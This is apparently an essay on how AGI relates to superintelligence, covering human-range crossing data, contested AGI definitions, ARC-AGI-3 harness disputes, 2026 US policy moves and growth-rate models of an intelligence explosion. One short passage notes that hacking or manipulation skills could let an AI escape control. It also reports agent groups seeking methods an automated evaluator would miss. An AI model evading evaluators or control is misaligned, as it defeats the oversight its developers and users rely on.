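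The human range can be narrow when measured by physical differences between brains and wide when measured by what people can achieve. Einstein's brain was physically much like anyone else's, but hardly anyone else could have produced general relativity. Yudkowsky's comparison is persuasive if the effort needed to improve an AI depends on physical differences like those between brains, but if it depends on differences in what people can achieve, an AI could take a long time to cross the human range.

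Past programs provide some evidence. AI Impacts measured how long machines took to pass from one human level to another in several tasks.

| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human (2006) | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner (about 1956) | Above the best human (1994) | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner (1987 or earlier) | Above the best human (2017) | More than 30 years |
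| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
| Sorting photographs into categories | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Chess has the most detailed record. Players have Elo ratings, which rise when they beat strong opponents, and a beginner's rating is about 800. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program reached that level in 1957, though the source for the rating is weak. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but a single match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2902 and Kasparov's was 2851.

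Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year on average between 1957 and 2006. By July 2020 the best was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka, so progress continued at much the same average pace after programs passed the human champion. At 43 points a year, a program would take about 32 years to go from an average player's rating of 1500 to 2882, the highest any human had reached, so the range of human ability is wide, at least in chess.

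Evidence for the other tasks is weaker. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, warns that early Go programs didn't play in tournaments, so their ratings are informed guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* found conflicting accounts of that game's history, and estimates that the crossing took at least 33 years. Draughts programs reached perfect play in 2007, only thirteen years after passing people, so some tasks leave little room for improvement beyond the best human. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate attempt to collect such histories, notes that researchers tested some programs only against experts, which makes it hard to tell when those programs passed weaker players.

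AI crossed the human range faster in the medical and image tasks, but those ranges are smaller. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, the first automated systems were already just below expert level, but reaching it still took about ten years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs took over fourteen years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one. The StarCraft figure comes from AI Impacts' summary of its histories.

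These results are evidence against the idea that AI always passes quickly through the human range, but they don't show that crossing it will take decades in future. The time depends on how fast AI improves as well as how wide the range is. If computing power per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it rose by a factor of roughly 400 million over the 49 years that chess programs took to cross the range. Effective compute growing tenfold a year would rise by the same factor in less than nine years. The comparison is rough, because chess programs also gained from better algorithms and bigger budgets, but it shows how AI could now cross a wide range much faster.

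AI Impacts also asked whether progress might jump as AI approaches the human level. It defines a discontinuity as an advance well beyond what past progress would predict, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Discontinuities of more than ten years are rare across technologies, and AI Impacts had verified only about five. It found no convincing argument for a large one near AGI, though it considered the question open. It also doubted that competing with humans is a threshold at all, because people vary in skill and a machine's advantage over them varies by task.

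This analysis predates today's large language models, so it can't settle what will happen with them, but it weakens predictions of a sudden leap past humanity. The argument from uneven skills is unaffected, because the machine in the first table had no human-like stage even though it improved by the same number of points every year.

### What an uneven system would still lack

AI may lag behind humans at some skills for years, particularly if continual learning or long-range planning requires a new paradigm. Until it catches up, people would keep the jobs that depend on those skills, and those jobs would limit how much AI could achieve with its other abilities. That limit would also give companies a strong reason to automate those jobs next.

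A system with such gaps would be easier to control. If it couldn't plan more than a few days ahead, it would need people to make its long-term plans, and they could refuse. A company that combined human planners with ordinary software might also outperform it in any business where success depends on planning.

This protection depends on which skills the AI lacks. AISafety.info points out that an AI doesn't have to be an AGI to escape control, since great skill at hacking might make it practically impossible to shut down, and skill at manipulating people could have a similar effect. Genewein and colleagues report that when groups of AI agents couldn't reach a goal by standard methods, they regularly began to coordinate and look for other methods, sometimes ones that an automated evaluator would miss. Those agents were still below human level in important respects.

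Organisations are harder to surpass than individuals because they can give each task to the person who does it best. The machine in year 8 plans 20 percent better than an ordinary person, but a large company probably employs people who plan better than that. The company can also use the machine for mathematics and keep its own planners, so its abilities rise as the machine's do. To outperform the company, the machine would have to be better than its employees at the skills that still matter after the company has adopted AI.

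Running more copies of an AI helps only partly, because identical copies share the same weaknesses. If one copy can't learn from experience, the other 100 million can't either. A group might work around some gaps, for instance by keeping written records to make up for poor memory.

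## The view that the two stages are only a convention

Uneven systems are hard to classify, and some critics conclude that AGI and superintelligence are labels that people could have placed elsewhere or done without. Critics often conflate three claims. The first is that the boundary of AGI is vague, so some systems are neither clearly AGI nor clearly something less. The second is that the boundary is arbitrary, meaning nothing changes there that would justify a line. The third and most radical is that the order is wrong, because superintelligence could come before AGI or without it.

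A vague boundary isn't necessarily arbitrary, nor is an arbitrary one necessarily vague. Nobody can name the minute when night begins, but night isn't an arbitrary category, because it depends on the sun setting. A voting age of 18 is exact but arbitrary, since 17 or 19 might have worked as well.

### Competing tests, different verdicts

Aguilera Briones, in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions of AGI by what each counts as the achievement. The paper then applies them all to the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim reconstructs an argument common between 2023 and 2025, and the evidence comes from 2024 and 2025. One definition is from the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns skills it had no preparation for. His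 ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that are easy for people and hard to memorise.

| What counts as the achievement | Example | Is the system AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | The popular view that AI already writes and codes better than most people | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic value | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace most labour |
| A place on a grid | Morris and colleagues | Only "Emerging" |
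| A full profile of mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | No, mainly because of long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Chollet | No, since the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24 percent of the puzzles |
| Nothing, because no single threshold makes sense | Critics who consider intelligence a value judgement | No verdict |

The claim and the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues both compare the machine with a "well-educated adult", but they set different requirements. Someone who counts performance on tasks can choose the tasks, and the machine only has to beat the adult at those. Hendrycks and colleagues require it to match the adult in all ten domains. People can therefore agree on the human standard and every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

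Aguilera Briones doubts that better evidence will end such disputes, and compares "intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms from politics, art and morality that both describe and praise a thing, so people who agree on the facts keep arguing about the word. Aguilera Briones chose and graded the definitions alone, without independent raters. But the conflicting verdicts come mostly from other researchers' published results, so they don't depend much on the grades.

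A defender of the two stages can answer that the definitions conflict over intermediate systems. A pocket calculator fails every definition that sets a threshold. A machine that could learn any job as fast as a person and do it as well would pass nearly all of them. On this view, the conflict is evidence that the boundary is vague, and it should shrink as AI improves, an expectation that the last two years have tested.

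### Disputes over whether AGI has arrived

In December 2025 Altman suggested to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI might already have gone by almost unnoticed, and said its effect on society had been surprisingly small (*Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, 2025). Windows Central reported both remarks in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. Altman had made a similar prediction a year earlier, when The Verge quoted him as saying that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way".

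His colleague Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put AGI in the future when he said in a 2026 interview, Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was over and that the technology "is going to go to AGI". The two men run the same company and know the same models. Altman's remark is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Such a system could have so little effect only if hardly anybody used it for that work.

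The most detailed dispute concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test. The test consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave Astra two scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

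The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compresses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

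| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including TNW, had printed between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent scored by the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the adapter, while Sol's came from the Standard harness.

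OpenAI had criticized the Standard harness before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it argued that retaining reasoning and compressing histories gave a more accurate measure of GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims a score of 99.95 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 percent. Strands Agents was testing its own product, but its result also suggests that scores depend heavily on the harness.

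There are reasonable arguments for each harness. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a move ago, and the adapter gives the model a similar memory. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to win with only its own notes. The disagreement is partly about whether the "system" is the model alone or the model together with the software around it. Most definitions of AGI don't specify which.

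With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and on 96 percent of levels Astra needed fewer actions than the median for people who finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, called the result "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

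ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games cover a narrow range of skills. They have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of what people deal with. So although a low score can show that a system falls short of AGI, a perfect score can't show that it is AGI. ARC Prize said this about perfect scores when it launched ARC-AGI-3, which weakens the objection critics may raise that it moves the target by building a harder test whenever AI masters the last one.

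Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of claims about AGI, has tried to avoid a moving target by naming his test in advance. His general objection is that neural networks do well on material like their training data and fail unpredictably elsewhere. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that by 2029 no AI would manage three of these five tasks:

- follow a film and answer questions about it
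- do the same with a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of working code from a description in ordinary language
- turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

The recent surge in machine-checked mathematics suggests that the last task may be within reach. The kitchen task requires a robot, which most definitions of AGI do not. So even a test with a deadline and a stake depends on a choice that other people would make differently.

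Improvements in AI have changed one verdict in the table, because Chollet's approach no longer gives a clear "no". They have also started a new argument about harnesses. The defender's expectation that the definitions will converge is still plausible, but they are unlikely to do so on a particular day.

### Is there one quantity that rises?

Other critics, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. They think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. AI could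 become another of those tools and add to human power without overtaking it.

They also treat inventing a method, building products from it and adopting those products as separate steps. Before a hospital can use a new diagnostic program, somebody has to make it safe, regulators have to approve it and doctors have to reorganise their work. Each step has its own pace, so a rise in a model's ability doesn't produce an equal rise in its effects.

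In a companion essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI would have no moment like the first atomic bomb test, which left nobody in doubt that the bomb existed. If people define AGI by ability, a system could qualify without any particular consequence, and if they define it by its effect on the economy, they will be able to date it only in retrospect. This is an argument that the boundary between the two stages is arbitrary, and Altman's remark that AGI might have come without much happening fits it rather well.

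The argument is strongest for the economy as a whole and weaker for AI research, where the company that trains a new model can use it the same day, without having to satisfy a regulator or a sceptical customer. If a threshold matters anywhere, it would be in AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think bottlenecks will slow research too, but whether this objection holds depends on the returns to research.

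They raise another difficulty for definitions of superintelligence. Some tasks may have a ceiling not far above human performance, because luck or missing information limits everyone. For example, they expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Draughts, which programs already play perfectly, is another case. If enough tasks are like this, no machine can meet a definition that requires it to be *far* better than people at virtually all tasks. Supporters of such a definition can restrict it to tasks that leave room for improvement, but then somebody has to choose those tasks.

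In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, describes a future with many AI services instead of a single AGI. He starts from how companies develop software. They build a service for a particular job, such as translating documents or designing circuits, and improve it until it does that job well. AI research also consists of such jobs, including proposing designs, running tests and comparing results. As companies automate these jobs, they get a service that develops other services. When a new task comes up, this service produces a program for it.

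The whole collection could then do anything a general machine could do, and improve quickly, although no program in it would have broad abilities or goals of its own. Protein prediction might become superhuman decades before negotiation, for example, and nobody could identify one machine as the first AGI.

AI has developed only partly as Drexler described. The leading models are broader than he expected. The same model can translate, write code and explain a contract, and developers have found it cheaper to adapt one such model than to build many separate programs. But models often perform best when combined with tools and other copies of themselves, as the harness results suggest. Drexler's collection of services would also have to cross a threshold, when the services together cover nearly everything people can do. His account therefore keeps the threshold but applies it to an industry instead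 of a single machine, which makes it harder to see.

**Is human intelligence general?** Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist, attacks the "G" in AGI. He holds that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to people because they can't imagine the problems that lie outside it. In an exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025, he supported this with a counting argument that runs roughly as follows:

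1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each can be on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different images.
2. Consider every rule that sorts those images into "yes" and "no". Each image can go either way, so the number of rules is 2 raised to the power of 2^1,000,000.
3. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If the state of each takes 32 bits to describe, all of them take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains, and no more rules than that for them to embody.
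4. The exponent for brains has 16 digits. The exponent for rules has about 301,000. People can therefore learn only a vanishing fraction of the possible rules.

Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can master every rule, but a general one can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Almost all the rules in the count are also useless. They are long lists of yes-or-no answers without any pattern, so the Legg-Hutter score gives them almost no weight.

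LeCun's argument that human intelligence is specialised refutes the claim that people can learn everything, but definitions of AGI rarely include that claim. They use human performance as the standard, which they can do even if human abilities are specialised. The argument does support the view that the human level has no special place among all possible levels of intelligence. People still have good reason to care about that level, because human jobs, laws and institutions depend on what humans can do.

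### Contracts, companies and governments

Some of the confusion comes from organisations that gain from defining the terms in a particular way. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI decides when anyone may announce its arrival, and that the announcement can move share prices and trigger regulation. The clearest example is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's early investments gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had been reached. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit if the declaration came late. The reported criterion for AGI, $100 billion in profit, was at least practical for a contract because accountants can check it.

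OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include those developed after AGI. OpenAI, an interested party, could therefore no longer make the decision alone, and less depended on it. The companies' announcement did not define AGI, so the panel would have to choose among disputed definitions.

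Several companies have changed their stated goal. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November. Few of them set a threshold for superintelligence. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the term "personal superintelligence" for an assistant that helps people reach their own goals. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman preferred systems that are superhuman in a particular field, such as medicine, and so lack the breadth that Bostrom's definition requires.

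Altman has come closest to a criterion. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Fortune*, he told *Die Welt* that AI might soon make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. Around the same time, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he described the company's aim as "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if the differences hardly mattered. The public statements are consistent with companies needing a grander word once "AGI" had become ordinary, but also with companies moving on to the next goal because their models had improved.

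The US government has gone furthest in separating the word "superintelligence" from its meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text, which justifies the change on the grounds that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. Trump gave a shorter reason, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*: "We’re using the word super because the other word is a fake word."

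The order defines its new term, "Super Intelligence", as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The order's term therefore includes a program that suggests films. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

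The definition may not last, because the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the proposal by late November 2026 (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). The government does not have to publish it, and only Congress can change the statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that, until then, federal language may diverge from state laws and international standards that still refer to AI.

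On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its commitments at length. They apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models". The signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of this requires anyone to decide whether a model is superintelligent, so the term "Super Intelligence" in the title has no practical effect.

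A bill from the same month uses nearly the same word for something its sponsors want to ban. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a few days before the order. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, *or* that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A program that could only design viruses might qualify under the second half. The bill defines "advanced" AI by a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training, which is arbitrary but which a regulator can check. A new government department would adjust the threshold every year.

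All this is good evidence that people use the terms for their own purposes, but very little evidence about how AI develops. Calling a film recommender a superintelligence doesn't make it resemble GPT-6 Astra, and officials who need to distinguish the two systems will soon want another word for the difference.

### Could superintelligence come first?

If the definitions of AGI and superintelligence compare machines with the same people on the same tasks, and superintelligence requires a larger margin, a machine can't become superintelligent before it reaches AGI. Any machine far better than humans at virtually all tasks is also at least as good as they are at most of them. It may meet both standards on its first day, for example if its skills are very uneven. The order follows from the definitions and gives no information about how AI will develop.

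If AGI and superintelligence are defined by different achievements, superintelligence can come first, making the gap between their dates negative. A system might make a discovery that had defeated every mathematician and still be unable to remember last week's work. It would be close to superintelligence by Altman's informal standard but not yet AGI by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. The virus-designing program would be an artificial superintelligence under the Sanders-Casar bill without being general at all. In Drexler's future, superhuman services could exist for decades without any machine that qualified as AGI.

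Whether the boundary is arbitrary is harder to settle than questions of vagueness or order, because it depends on whether anything changes there. Nothing in the disputes over Astra suggests that anything changes when a system equals a median adult or a well-educated one. But on the recursive account, the boundary that matters is the automation of AI research, and showing that "human level" is a convention does not show that progress continues unchanged once that research is automated.

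## Where Kurzweil and the recursive account part: the law of growth

Whether the automation of AI research marks a real boundary depends on whether AI progresses differently before and after it. Kurzweil extends the same growth curve through that point, while the recursive account has a steeper curve starting there. Both accounts include a feedback loop, though people often attribute one only to the recursive account. The two accounts differ on what sets the loop's pace.

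### Three schools of thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky separated the accounts in a short 2007 essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was annoyed that writers kept mixing three theories of the Singularity, and he gave each one a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date inventions such as AI fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
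| Event horizon | Minds more intelligent than people will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict that future, because predicting a mind takes at least equal intelligence | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can improve intelligence further, which closes a loop | Each improvement leads on average to more than one other of similar size, so intelligence rises rapidly to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

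Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another, and Vinge's 1993 essay, *The coming technological singularity*, combines them. Vinge relied largely on the trend in computer hardware when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected such minds to speed up progress, partly by creating still more intelligent ones, and thought people couldn't foresee the result.

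The schools' strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This means guessing what superhuman minds will do, which the event-horizon school considers impossible. It also contradicts the intelligence-explosion school, because researchers that think at the speed of transistors should make progress faster than people did. People did the research behind every point on the historical curve, so the curve can't show how fast AI researchers would work.

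The event horizon is easier to reconcile with forecasting than Yudkowsky's example suggests, because a weak chess player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) accepts a mild version of the claim. He compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole and considers it difficult but not impossible to see past. The conflict between a trend with predicted dates and an intelligence explosion is harder to resolve.

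In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky restates that conflict as a question about which kind of time Moore's law is measured in. The eighteen months per doubling might be calendar time or time as the researchers experience it. Past data fit both versions equally well, because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed.

He then imagines that the researchers are software running on the chips they design. After eighteen months their chips are twice as fast, so the next eighteen months of research take nine calendar months. The doubling after that takes four and a half. These intervals add up to 36 months, so computing speed would become infinite by then. In a continuous version of the model, y is the research time so far and e^y is the speed of the computers, which gives dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), approaches infinity as t approaches the date C.

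Yudkowsky offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with the researchers. It also makes the researchers faster but not more intelligent, although he considers greater intelligence the more interesting possibility.

### The feedback in Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's model also has a feedback loop. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, uses V for the computing power that a unit of money buys, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ for constants.

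1. V = c₁W. Computing power is proportional to knowledge.
2. dW/dt = c₂V. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power.
3. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself.
4. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting value. This is exponential growth.

To match the upward bend in his data, Kurzweil added N, the resources that the world spends on computation, which grow exponentially as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V:

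dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing both sides by W gives the percentage growth rate, c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that growth from time zero gives:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, with one exponential inside the exponent of another. It grows extremely fast but is finite at every date.

The extra acceleration in this model comes from N, the resources for research, which grow with time t whatever happens to W. If N instead grew in proportion to W, as it might if the computers supplied the researchers, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would reach infinity at a finite date. The two accounts therefore differ only in how N grows. It follows the growth of the economy in Kurzweil's equation, while on the recursive account AI adds to it as it improves.

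Kurzweil's second equation also makes the existing feedback look stronger than it probably is. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to computing power, engineers whose computers were a thousand times slower would learn a thousand times more slowly. Ten-year-old computers would be about that much slower than new ones if computing power doubled every year. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, Moore's law would slow only from a doubling every eighteen months to one every nineteen or so.

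Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel, and a commenter objected that engineers couldn't simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. He replied that Intel could connect many old machines together. Even if the commenter was right about simulation, people still had to think of the designs, and new computers didn't make them think a thousand times faster. So the equation is better suited to a world in which computers do the research than to the one that produced Kurzweil's data.

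Kurzweil does expect such a world, but only after a delay. He argues that a machine that has just passed the Turing test is comparable to an ordinary educated person, and that a hundred people from a shopping mall would make no progress if asked to improve human intelligence. He expects rapid acceleration only once machines match large numbers of trained scientists and engineers and work much faster than they do.

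### The equation Kurzweil rejected

Kurzweil saw that his model was close to one that reaches infinity. In the same appendix, he wrote dW/dt = W^a and noted that any exponent a above 1 gives infinite knowledge at a finite date. He also considered dW/dt = C^W, where C is a constant above 1. When C equals e, this is the equation Yudkowsky used three years later.

Kurzweil rejected these formulas because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear finite, and because the data so far matched a double exponential.

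Finite resources are a weak reason to prefer a double exponential to a hyperbolic curve, because nothing physical can follow a double exponential forever either. They mean that hyperbolic growth has to end, but not that it would end before AI had gone from the human level to superintelligence. The double exponential's fit to the data is a better reason, but the data come from a period when humans did the research, and growth since 2005 has been too slow to match that curve.

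Kurzweil's remarks about innovation support the equation he rejected. He calls V = c₁W, which makes computing power (V) proportional to knowledge (W), a conservative assumption because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. For example, a circuit that doubles a computer's speed and an algorithm that doubles it again make it four times as fast. If every unit of knowledge doubled computing power, V would be proportional to 2^W. By his second equation, W would then grow at a rate proportional to 2^W, which is the rejected formula with C equal to 2. Growth in his model stays finite partly because he adds the effects of innovations together, although he believes they usually multiply.

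He also derives the double exponential from a network effect. If a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, its total value for n users is proportional to n × log(n). Applying this rule to knowledge, W, gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, whose solution is a double exponential that stays finite at any finite time.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that a small change to this formula makes growth infinite in finite time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, solved dx/dt = x(1 + log x) and also got a double exponential. When he squared the term (1 + log x), the solution became exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1. Kurzweil's evidence is a growth rate that roughly tripled during the twentieth century, and either formula would fit a tripling with suitable constants.

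Kevin Drum, blogging for the *Washington Monthly* in 2005, found something like an infinity in one of Kurzweil's own charts. The chart showed the time between major inventions and stopped about thirty years before Drum wrote. He extended it to the month before his post, when major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. The chart's time axis is logarithmic, so a straight line on it puts more and more inventions into the last years before the present.

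Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a line on such a graph, because it shows only that change sped up in the past. He said forecasters can extend a straight line when the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic, but they must still check that the trend won't run into a limit. He is right about the graph, but his check concerns physical limits to computing. A change in who does the research could also break the trend, possibly by making progress faster.

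### What the exponent does

Suppose, for example, that dW/dt = 0.7W^a, with W starting at 1 and t in years. The proportional growth rate is then 0.7W^(a−1). It starts at 0.7 whatever the exponent a, which is about one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil reported in 2005. After that, it stays constant if a is 1, rises if a is above 1 and falls if a is below 1.

**If a = 1**, the solution is W = e^(0.7t), so t = ln(W)/0.7. The natural logarithm of a billion is about 20.7, so a billionfold gain takes 20.7/0.7, or about 30 years.

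**If a is not 1**, move W to one side to get W^(−a) dW = 0.7 dt, and integrate from the start:

(W^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a) = 0.7t

**With a = 1.2**, this becomes t = (1 − W^(−0.2))/0.14. When W is a billion, W^(−0.2) is about 0.016, so t is about 7.03 years. As W grows without limit, W^(−0.2) shrinks to zero and t approaches 1/0.14, so W becomes infinite at about 7.14 years.

**With a = 0.8**, it becomes t = (W^0.2 − 1)/0.14. For a billion, W^0.2 is about 63.1, so t is about 444 years.

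The table adds a double exponential, in which the growth rate starts at 0.7 and rises by about 5 percent each calendar year.

| Growth law | Years to tenfold | Years to a thousandfold | Years to a millionfold | Years to a billionfold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 4.2 | 21 | 106 | 444 | Never |
| a = 1 (exponential) | 3.3 | 9.9 | 20 | 30 | Never |
| Double exponential | 3.0 | 8.0 | 14 | 18 | Never |
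| a = 1.2 (hyperbolic) | 2.6 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 7.03 | 7.14 |

The pattern arises because the doubling time changes. With a = 1.2, the first doubling takes eleven months and each later one is 13 percent shorter than the one before. With a = 0.8, the first takes nearly thirteen months and each later one is 15 percent longer than the one before, so the thirtieth takes 59 years.

All four curves reach a tenfold gain within two to four and a half years, so they would be hard to tell apart early on, especially with noisy measurements. By the time the difference was obvious, the hyperbolic curve would be close to the point at which it becomes infinite.

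Whether a formula reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it grows. Moravec points out that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, however distant. With an exponent of 1.01, growth reaches infinity after 143 years, but a billionfold gain takes 27 years, hardly less than with plain exponential growth. A curve can also grow very fast without ever reaching infinity. Kurzweil's network formula, multiplied by the same 0.7, gives a billionfold gain in 4.4 years, much sooner than the hyperbolic curve with the 1.01 exponent. For the gap between AGI and superintelligence, what matters is how long a particular gain takes, and a double exponential might produce it sooner than a hyperbolic curve.

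W in these equations could be knowledge or computing power, and growth in either is different from growth in intelligence. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy illustrates this with chess programs, whose ratings rose steadily but required exponential improvement in both computing power and algorithms. A scale that turns exponential input into a straight line works like a logarithm, and Kurzweil's trend would look far less dramatic on it. A true singularity would remain, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite.

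### Solomonoff's model of 1985

Long before these exchanges, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had worked out a hyperbolic model and put dates to it. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) includes the researchers themselves in its equations. In these, c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community equal to 1; x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1; and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers.

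- dc/dt = Rx. A fixed budget adds more artificial researchers each year as computers get cheaper.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac. The growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers.

Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the human community alone doubles x every four years. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, c is 2 and x doubles every two years.

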